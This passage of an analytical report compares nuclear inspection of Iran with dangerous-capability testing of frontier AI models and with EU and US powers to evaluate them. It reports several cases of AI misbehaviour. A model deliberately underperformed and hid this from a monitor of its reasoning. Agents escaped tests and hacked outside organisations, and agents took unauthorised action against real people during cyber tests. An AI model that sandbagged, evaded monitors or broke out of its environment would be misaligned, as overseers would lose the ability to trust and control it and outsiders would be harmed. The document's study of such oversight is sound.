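The Cairo agreement broke down after a separate dispute over Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal. Britain, France and Germany had asked the UN Security Council to restore its old sanctions over those breaches, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran responded by moving to suspend the agreement. Iran formally ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

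### Why 440.9 kilograms is not a current inventory

The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the morning of the first attack. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The agency calculated the other 8 from Iran's reports up to the day before the attack and the plants' past operating records. News reports often give the total as Iran's current stock.

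Uranium enriched to 60 per cent made up less than 5 per cent of Iran's enriched uranium by weight, but it was by far the most important part, because about 99 per cent of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is done by that point. The stock contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, based on the agency's threshold of 25 kilograms per weapon.

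Nobody outside Iran has measured the stock since. Some of it may lie intact in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium of this grade. Bombs may have burst some containers, and Iran may have moved others, or diluted or further enriched the uranium in them. According to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025), the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. By mid-November 2026, the agency had missed about 17 of these checks.

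Inspectors may not be able to fully restore this continuity of knowledge, even if Iran gives them access to every site. Suppose they return and find 400 kilograms. The missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly enough for a bomb. Iran might say that the bombing destroyed the material. Inspectors could look for contamination and crushed containers, but in a collapsed tunnel they might never account for the last few kilograms. Iraq had the same trouble proving that it had destroyed its weapons, but in Iran's case foreign bombs may have destroyed the evidence.

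The loss began with the war, since inspectors were still measuring the uranium until the attacks. Najafi blames the war for all of it, but the war does not explain why Iran has since refused to provide the written report on the material that its safeguards agreement requires after such an event. It also does not explain the gap that Iran opened in the centrifuge records in 2021.

The inspectors' absence has also put governments back where Norvane began. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that diplomacy without inspectors depends on each country's own intelligence estimates, so negotiators have no agreed facts to start from. In February 2026 the agency was studying commercial satellite images of vehicles outside the Isfahan tunnels. It could ask what the vehicles were doing there but could not send inspectors to check.

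### Which nuclear sites came under attack again in 2026?

The United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026, two days after Grossi attended a round of indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a newspaper in Benin, wrote that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had all been attacked again, but the agency's report of 4 June records new damage at only one of the three.

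| Site | What Iran or the press reported | What the IAEA recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Attacks in March | Damage to the entrances of the underground enrichment plant and to other buildings |
| Fordow and Isfahan | Attacked again | No new damage listed by 4 June |
| Bushehr power station | Iranian notices of attacks on four dates | Damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor |
| Khondab heavy water plant | Attack on 27 March | Severe damage, but the agency does not class the plant as a nuclear facility |
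| Ardakan uranium ore plant | Attack on 27 March | An Iranian report of the attack |
| Darkhovin power station, unfinished | American strikes in July | Too late for the June report |

At least one enrichment site therefore came under attack again. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* is the source for Ardakan, and Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026) attributes the claim about Darkhovin to Iran's foreign ministry. The evidence for Fordow and Isfahan is much weaker. The agency was relying on satellite pictures, which can show a wrecked entrance but not the inside of a tunnel, so the lack of a report from the agency does not prove that nothing happened there.

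### The referral to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board waited 15 months. When four Western governments introduced the resolution that ended the delay, they said the Board had repeatedly put off the report to give Iran time to change course (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). During that time Iran suffered two military campaigns and the return of UN sanctions, both far more severe than a referral, so the Board had little left to threaten when it finally acted.

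Inspectors had one real chance to return, in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). According to Iran, the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later and resumed its attacks. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic organisation, said that inspectors could not enter damaged sites without an agreed protocol for wartime inspections (Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

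On 9 September the Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions. FDD expects no new penalties, because China and Russia can veto them. Both countries also deny that the sanctions restored in 2025 are valid.

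A few days later Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. The agency had also inspected Bushehr in early June 2026 and other undamaged sites the previous autumn, although some news reports called this latest visit the only one since June 2025. In a report of 13 November the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards a full return, according to Arab News. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met.

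The Board met again that week, and on 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of the sites while it refused to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Inspectors were still shut out at the beginning of December.

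### Is there any good reason to keep inspectors out?

The four Western governments say that there is "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" for keeping inspectors away from the damaged sites (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). That wording covers radiation and chemical hazards but not air raids, which could still endanger inspectors. The United States, one of the four governments, was still bombing Iran. Its aircraft struck a missile site on an Iranian island two days before the November statement, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

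Najafi argues that the war has made access impossible, citing the treaty law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances, and notes that the agency itself withdrew its staff for safety reasons. This is a reasonable argument for keeping people out of a tunnel at Isfahan during an air campaign, but a poor one for the 13 facilities that the agency found untouched after the first war, most of which Iran has also closed. Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, barely five weeks after the last attack it had reported there, so nearby danger did not make inspection impossible when Iran wanted it.

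Iran's other argument is that attackers could use inspectors' information to target its facilities, a claim its mission in Vienna made on 18 November, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). Gharibabadi suspected that the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran can worry about this without proof that the agency has passed on secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that a state will refuse monitoring that makes an attack on it more effective, and the American use of inspections in Iraq gave Iran a precedent for this concern.

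Inspection data probably contributed little to the first attacks. The locations of Natanz and Fordow had been public for years, and inspectors never reached the Isfahan plant, so nothing they saw there can have led to the attack on it. The fear that inspections could help an attacker is much more plausible now. An attacker already knows where the damaged plants are, but not whether the centrifuges underneath still work or which tunnel holds the uranium, and an inspector's report would reveal both. The Board asked for this kind of detail in its November 2025 resolution, telling the agency to report the locations of the uranium as well as the amounts.

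The Jewish Press, which supports the attacks, replies that openness is the best protection against them. The record only partly supports this. Israel bombed both Iran's enrichment plants and Iraq's Osirak reactor while those countries were admitting inspectors to them. But the inspectors in Iran had been reporting a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, for which Iran had no convincing civilian use. Openness can protect a state only if what inspectors find is reassuring and the other side is willing to be reassured. In 2025 the findings in Iran were not reassuring, and Iran has reason to doubt that the other side is willing to be reassured.

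### What could answer the fear of targeting?

The simplest protection would be to limit what the agency publishes. It could tell the Board how much uranium it had verified and keep the locations in a restricted file in Vienna. Governments would lose little, because they mainly need to know whether any uranium is missing. But officials at international organisations already assume that a few states can read some of their files, so Iran would have to expect a location to leak eventually.

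It would be safer if inspectors never learned where the uranium was stored. Iran could bring the containers to a building of its choice, where inspectors would weigh them, measure the enrichment, compare the results with their records from before the war and attach seals. Iran could then take the containers away and present them again a month later. The agency would know how much uranium there was without knowing where Iran kept it between inspections. This would give the agency less than full continuity of knowledge, but far more than it has now.

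Inspectors would have little need to search the Isfahan tunnels for the old stock if Iran presented all 440.9 kilograms. If it presented only 300, they would have to look for the rest, and the map of the tunnels would matter again. The method therefore works best if Iran is hiding nothing, and it would not reveal new production elsewhere. Satellite pictures show heavy construction in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that the agency has never inspected (Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog spots construction activity at Iran's suspected nuclear site*). Analysts at a Washington research centre doubt that the site can enrich uranium yet.

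Moving the uranium would also expose it to attack, because it has some protection inside a mountain but none on a lorry or in a warehouse. Iran would need a promise that nobody would attack during the measurement, and only the United States and Israel could give it. Attacks followed the Geneva talks and the June memorandum, so a private assurance would probably not be enough. A public pledge covering named dates and routes, with Russian or Chinese observers present, would at least bring worse consequences for a country that broke it.

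The agency could begin with steps that carry less risk. Inspectors could return to the undamaged research reactors, which hold little that an attacker would need to find, and Iran could hand over, in Tehran, plans of the Isfahan plant with the tunnel entrances and depths removed. Iran's response would help show how much of its refusal comes from fear of an attack. If it mainly fears for its tunnels, it could accept these steps quickly, but if it wants to keep its uranium uncounted or trade access for an end to sanctions, it has reason to keep refusing. Eslami's demand that the agency first condemn the attacks fits less well with fear of an attack, because a condemnation would not prevent one. Grossi had already told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

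Even if the data were protected, most of the danger of an attack would remain. In the terms used for Kestria, what matters to Iran is r − a, the amount by which admitting inspectors lowers the chance of an attack. Keeping the data secret can prevent an inspection from raising a, but Iran also has to believe that a is well below r. In September 2026, President Donald Trump was threatening to bomb Pickaxe Mountain before any inspector had been inside. Iran would gain from opening the site only if he said which findings would make him call off the attack.

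## Can a dangerous-capability finding serve as an intelligence finding does?

In the nuclear and chemical cases, governments had to discover from outside what another government was hiding, but the company that builds an AI model is usually the first to learn that it is dangerous. The company's tests may produce a dangerous-capability finding, which is evidence that a model can carry out acts such as cyberattacks or weapons development, or give serious help with them. Such a finding can partly serve the same purpose as an intelligence finding, because it gives outsiders a specific reason to investigate. But it seldom shows that anyone has broken a rule, and it can be out of date within weeks.

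### How testers reach a finding

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause harm and what now stops them. OpenAI assumes that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon would mainly lack practical laboratory skills. The tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, therefore measure whether the model can work out why an experiment failed. If novices would instead get stuck elsewhere, such as on buying materials, a high score would be weak evidence of danger.

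Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They may turn off the filters around the model, give it software tools and plenty of computing time, and use a version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. A poor result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

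Finally, the testers compare the result with a threshold, and small choices can decide the outcome. In one test of laboratory know-how, OpenAI used the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent as its threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to be cautious, the score rose to 90 per cent.

### Three findings from 2026

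The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

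The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Because the model made only ten attempts, its three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

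The evidence was uneven. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI's specialists then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, supervising it without giving advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the copy it had attacked lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

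Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra many hours and up to 64 helper agents, which may explain the difference, so Irregular's results do not refute OpenAI's finding. OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on a few long runs that its own staff supervised, and Irregular's results alone would have given much less reason for it.

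Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk than an earlier model, Mythos 5, so any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

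Anthropic has also changed the wording of its higher threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach, since a model could help a team a good deal without replacing such specialists. Kestria cannot redefine its threshold in this way, because the IAEA decides how much uranium counts as enough for a bomb.

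### How these findings differ from arms-control intelligence

| Finding | Who holds the evidence | What it shows | Who could repeat the test | What could make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvane on the hillside hall | A rival government | A probable breach | Nobody, but inspectors can take new samples | Kestria moves the centrifuges |
| AISI on Mythos Preview | A government tester with access to the model | Ability against undefended networks | Anyone with the same version and AISI's simulation | A newer version |
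| OpenAI on Astra | The developer | Ability against some well-protected software | Testers with the unfiltered model and enough time | Better tools or a newer version |
| Anthropic on Opus 5 | The developer | Possible help with known weapons, but not novel ones | Testers with the model and scarce experts | A newer version or a reworded threshold |

Because the developer holds most of the evidence, self-reporting replaces espionage. A developer's report that its model is dangerous is fairly credible when it sets back the developer's plans, as when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A developer might still exaggerate, since a model that can break into browsers will also impress customers. Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose that 30 per cent of new models have a dangerous ability and that developers' tests detect 70 per cent of these. If a developer always reports what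 it finds, a model with no reported danger still has an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the developer reports only half of its findings, the chance is 22 per cent, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of developer it is.

A company does not usually break a rule just by having a model that can attack a network. Defenders want such models too, to find flaws before attackers do. In this respect, a dangerous model is more like a declared enrichment plant, which the IAEA monitors without accusing anyone, than like Kestria's hidden hall. A capability finding is therefore a better argument for routine monitoring than for an accusation. This also makes it less awkward to request access than to request a challenge inspection.

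Unlike what Norvane's engineer saw, a model test can be repeated. Testers need the same version of the model, the same tasks and a similar computing budget for this, and they may also need people who are hard to find. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic finding, notes how much that finding depended on human-intensive evaluations. Publishing the tasks would help others check a result, but later models might then learn the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected with the browser test.

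A new version of a model can quickly make a finding out of date. By May 2026 AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, which completed the same network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, two equally able versions would produce a jump at least that large almost one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. A finding that a version lacks a dangerous capability can become unreliable even if the version stays the same, because someone may later give it better tools or more computing time. A finding that a version is dangerous lasts longer, because that version can normally still do what it has already done.

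### Does a high score mean practical help?

A language model's biology score is less direct evidence of a threat than hidden centrifuges are. Centrifuges can enrich uranium, but a model's user still has to do the laboratory work. AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, Astra scored 56 per cent, while the experts averaged 22.

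In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, while the rest could use only the internet. Neither group received a protocol or instructions on which materials to choose.

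Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few finished that the result fits anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of it succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

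The trial is good evidence that a model's benchmark scores can differ from how much it helps in practice, but weak evidence about Astra or Opus 5, because it used models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended.

A hacking trial found a similar gap. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave about half of 157 participants access to AI models from 2025. Access made little statistically clear difference to whether people completed a full attack. On the easiest attack, novices gained 18 percentage points and technically trained participants gained 5. But the gap matters less for hacking than for biology, because a model that attacks a network by itself does not need a skilled user. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview carried out the steps on its own.

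Trials with people are probably the best evidence of practical help, but they are so slow that a regulator that waited for them would usually be judging an old model. Aguirre and colleagues finished their trial in January 2026 and published it in late May. Before Mythos Preview appeared, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the models in the trial fell about one doubling further behind before it was published.

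### What could an outsider check?

The preprint *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that developers could give third-party auditors. It bases the levels on published practice, research and expert discussions, and aims to clarify what a European code of practice means by "appropriate" access. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last two columns apply the levels to the kinds of claims developers make.

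| Level | What the outsider receives | Claims the outsider can check | Claims that remain hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers with the model, including versions without refusal training or filters; its written reasoning; a list of safeguards; at least 20 working days | The model can do something dangerous; its safeguards stop obvious misuse | The model cannot do something dangerous |
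| AL2 | The right to retrain the model on chosen data; the probabilities behind its answers; the filters' responses; a description of the company's test methods | The model stays below a threshold even after retraining; the company's test methods are sound | The model is not concealing an ability; the company has reported all its results |
| AL3 | The model's internal computations; full test records; details of the training data; rules for staff access; more than 20 working days | The published results match the records; the company handled dangerous training data as it claims; the model shows no internal signs of concealed ability | The company has no other model that it has not mentioned |

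Confirming that a model is dangerous takes much less access than confirming that it is safe. One working attack proves that the model has the ability, and an outsider with AL1 access can produce one. If the outsider's attacks all fail, the model may be incapable or the outsider may have asked in the wrong way. Retraining the model with AL2 access can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

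Unlike a uranium sample, an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Evaluators raise this concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. But an outsider who can read only its answers and reasoning should not expect to notice if it did.

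The main argument for AL3 is that looking at the model's internal computations might help. Charnock and colleagues concede that the evidence for this comes from models whose inner workings are public. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 access on a closed commercial model. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies. For now, AL2 seems the better minimum when a company claims that its model is safe, while AL1 should be enough to confirm a danger that the company admits.

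### Does a dangerous model need outside inspectors?

If OpenAI already accepts that Astra can break into well-protected systems, confirmation from an outsider is unlikely to change any decision. It is much less certain whether the safeguards work, so the outsider should try to defeat them and check who in the company can use the unfiltered model.

Outside tests of ability are more valuable when a developer reports that a powerful new model is not dangerous than when it reports danger. In the earlier example, an honest clean report left an 11 per cent chance of danger. A second, independent test with a 70 per cent chance of detection would reduce this to less than 4 per cent. Merely repeating the developer's questions would hardly change the figure. A rule that sent inspectors only to models with a dangerous-capability finding would therefore direct the tests of ability to the models that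 need them least.

Access can also spread dangerous knowledge. Nuclear inspectors can confirm that a hall contains centrifuges without acquiring one, but a tester who proves that a model can attack a browser has created a usable attack. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could misuse an unfiltered model, leak ways around its filters, or carry trade secrets from one company to another. Testing can also cause accidental harm. In July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs of a single cyber test.

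These are good reasons to limit who gets access and where they work, but not to exclude outsiders altogether. If 500 employees can already use an unfiltered model, ten vetted evaluators add 2 per cent to the number of people who could leak something. They would have to be far less careful than the employees to change the risk much. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that resemble managed access, such as accounts that expire, records of everything an evaluator does, and tests on the company's own servers. Developers can also share details with evaluators without making them public. OpenAI did not publish its scenarios for biological attacks, but shared them with selected third parties. Accidents can also happen when tests are kept in-house, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test.

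The other objection is that a developer may stop looking for dangers if finding them brings penalties. North Korea agreed to let inspectors take swipe samples before it knew how much the samples could reveal, but an AI company has a better idea of what its tests might reveal and can decide not to run them.

Let F be what a finding costs the developer in delays, safeguards and inspections. Let e be the chance that the danger would come to light after release anyway, and H what the developer would then lose. If testing itself costs little, a developer that cares only about its own costs will test if

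eH > F

Suppose H is 20 and e is 10 per cent, so the developer's expected loss from not knowing is 2. If F is 3, of which 2 comes from the inspection, the developer is better off not knowing. If inspectors come whether or not it tests, the inspection no longer counts towards F, which falls to 1, and the developer is better off testing. Even with F at 3, it would be better off testing if outsiders tested released models often enough to raise e above 15 per cent.

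OpenAI looked for the danger in Astra and reported it, although this meant pausing some work and delaying parts of the release. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and companies that decide not to look don't announce that decision. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the finding. Its decision to report might have been harder if the finding had meant keeping the model off the market.

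A developer that wants a clean result can run a weak test instead of skipping testing. For some comparisons of models over time, AISI openly limits them to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. In its network simulation, it allowed up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. A company could choose a limit similar to the lower one to keep its model below a threshold, and still truthfully say it had tested the model.

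Access should therefore have triggers besides a positive finding, such as the release of a much more capable model, or missing or inadequate tests. The IAEA's special inspections likewise don't require proof of a violation. The rule should specify in advance how many attempts, how much computing time and which unfiltered versions of the model an adequate test requires, to avoid an argument over every request.

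## Which laws and agreements give outsiders access to a developer's models?

A standard for adequate testing is useful only if someone has the authority to require the test. The European Union has written that authority into law. New York relies mainly on disclosure, the White House on promises, and California's attorney general on a lawsuit. These differences matter most when a developer doesn't want to give outsiders access.

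### From an alert to a fine in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies whose models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk" across the Union have extra duties, including assessing and reducing that risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces these rules through its AI Office and gained its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Five articles of the Act set out the steps from a suspicion to a penalty.

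The route can begin with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give facts and reasons, but it need not accuse the company of breaking a rule. A simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules. With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, as it does under the test-ban treaty.

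The AI Office can also learn of a problem from engineers and contractors, who can report it and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's developer, but not anonymously.

The next step is usually a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand a company's safety documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

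Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a company's model after consulting a board of national representatives. To check compliance, the AI Office must first have requested information from the company and found it insufficient. It can investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert, without first requesting information.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the evaluators may see. The Commission can ask for source code, the servers that run the model, and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, which goes at least as far as AL3, the deepest level proposed by Charnock and colleagues. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators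 do, so the developer cannot study their questions and prepare its next model for them.

In addition to these powers over the model, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people, but only when it investigates AI systems under its own authority, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Those systems include products that a company builds on its own model, so inspectors might be able to enter a developer's offices to investigate its chatbot, even though they could not enter to investigate the model behind it.

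If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but *Article 101* lets the Commission fine companies that ignore them. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above 500 million euros, 3 per cent of that turnover. A company can also be fined for refusing access to its model, even if the model later proves harmless. North Korea faced no comparable automatic penalty when it refused a special inspection.

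### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, and the European Commission says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. It first used those powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

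In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

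In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

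No alert or evaluation had been made public by early December. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The panel could have sent an alert without announcing it, since the Act only requires it to tell the AI Office. The inquiry grew out of incidents the companies had disclosed themselves, so the part of the procedure designed for an outside finding remains untried.

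The inquiry may also fail on a point of law. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the July incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek points out that the duty to reduce systemic risks includes risks that arise from developing a model. The Commission's reading is plausible, but no court has ruled on it. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would begin only after release, although a model can break into someone's servers long before then.

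### One alert, followed to the end

Suppose a company called Brackwater sells a model called Heron in Europe. University researchers find that Heron can take over a simulated hospital network in 3 of 10 attempts. Brackwater has reported no dangerous cyber ability. An employee tells the AI Office anonymously that Brackwater stopped each of its own test runs after 2.5 million tokens.

The researchers send their results to members of the scientific panel, who repeat the test. In the vote, 34 members support an alert, 9 oppose it and 17 abstain. The alert passes but would have failed if four of its supporters had abstained. The AI Office informs the national representatives and asks Brackwater for its complete test records within two weeks. The Office can make this request without mentioning the employee because the alert is reason enough.

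The records confirm the low limit. The Commission then demands a version of Heron without filters, the right to retrain it and a month of access. It appoints three experts who have had no recent contracts with AI developers. They allow Heron 100 million tokens per attempt, and it takes over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. They also try to get the same help from the public version, and its filters fail often enough to worry them.

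Brackwater offers to check the identity of customers who want help with hacking tasks and to send the AI Office regular figures on blocked requests. The Commission can make these promises binding, reopen the case if Brackwater breaks them, and set the terms for receiving the figures in near real time. At this point the finding has led to monitoring, but nothing in the five articles requires this outcome. The Commission could also accept the promises and take no further action.

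If Brackwater refused access, it would face a fine of up to 300 million euros on a turnover of 10 billion. Before imposing the fine, the Commission would send Brackwater its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. Brackwater's outside lawyers could read the Commission's file under confidentiality rules. Iran was given less access than this. The EU's Court of Justice could later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that expected an evaluation to cost it more than 300 million euros might still prefer the fine, but refusing would not protect Heron from a restriction.

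Heron could stay on sale throughout. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, only if it makes an initial finding that the company has infringed the Act. The inadequate tests might be enough for such a finding, but the researchers' result would not be, because it shows that Heron is dangerous without showing that Brackwater broke a rule.

The procedure's main weakness is that the AI Act has no overall time limit, and the Commission sets each deadline itself. Under the 2015 Iran deal, by contrast, a dispute over access could last 24 days at most. If the vote takes a month, the records two weeks and the choice of experts another month, the evaluation starts after ten weeks or more, when Brackwater may already be selling Heron 2. The Commission should therefore word its request to also cover later versions of the model.

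### Disclosure and promises in the United States

New York's RAISE Act relies on what developers report. The governor's office said at the signing in December 2025 that large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its incident reports could give other authorities the findings they need, but testing a model would require a separate legal power.

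California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify a developer's models. Certification would help the developer defend itself in some lawsuits. In the terms used for Kestria, this raises b, the benefit of admitting outsiders. The scheme could also lead certifiers to compete for customers by being lenient. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, addressed this danger by proposing a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

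Outside audits were still a proposal at the federal level in November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a bill that would make developers submit the most powerful models to independent security audits. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

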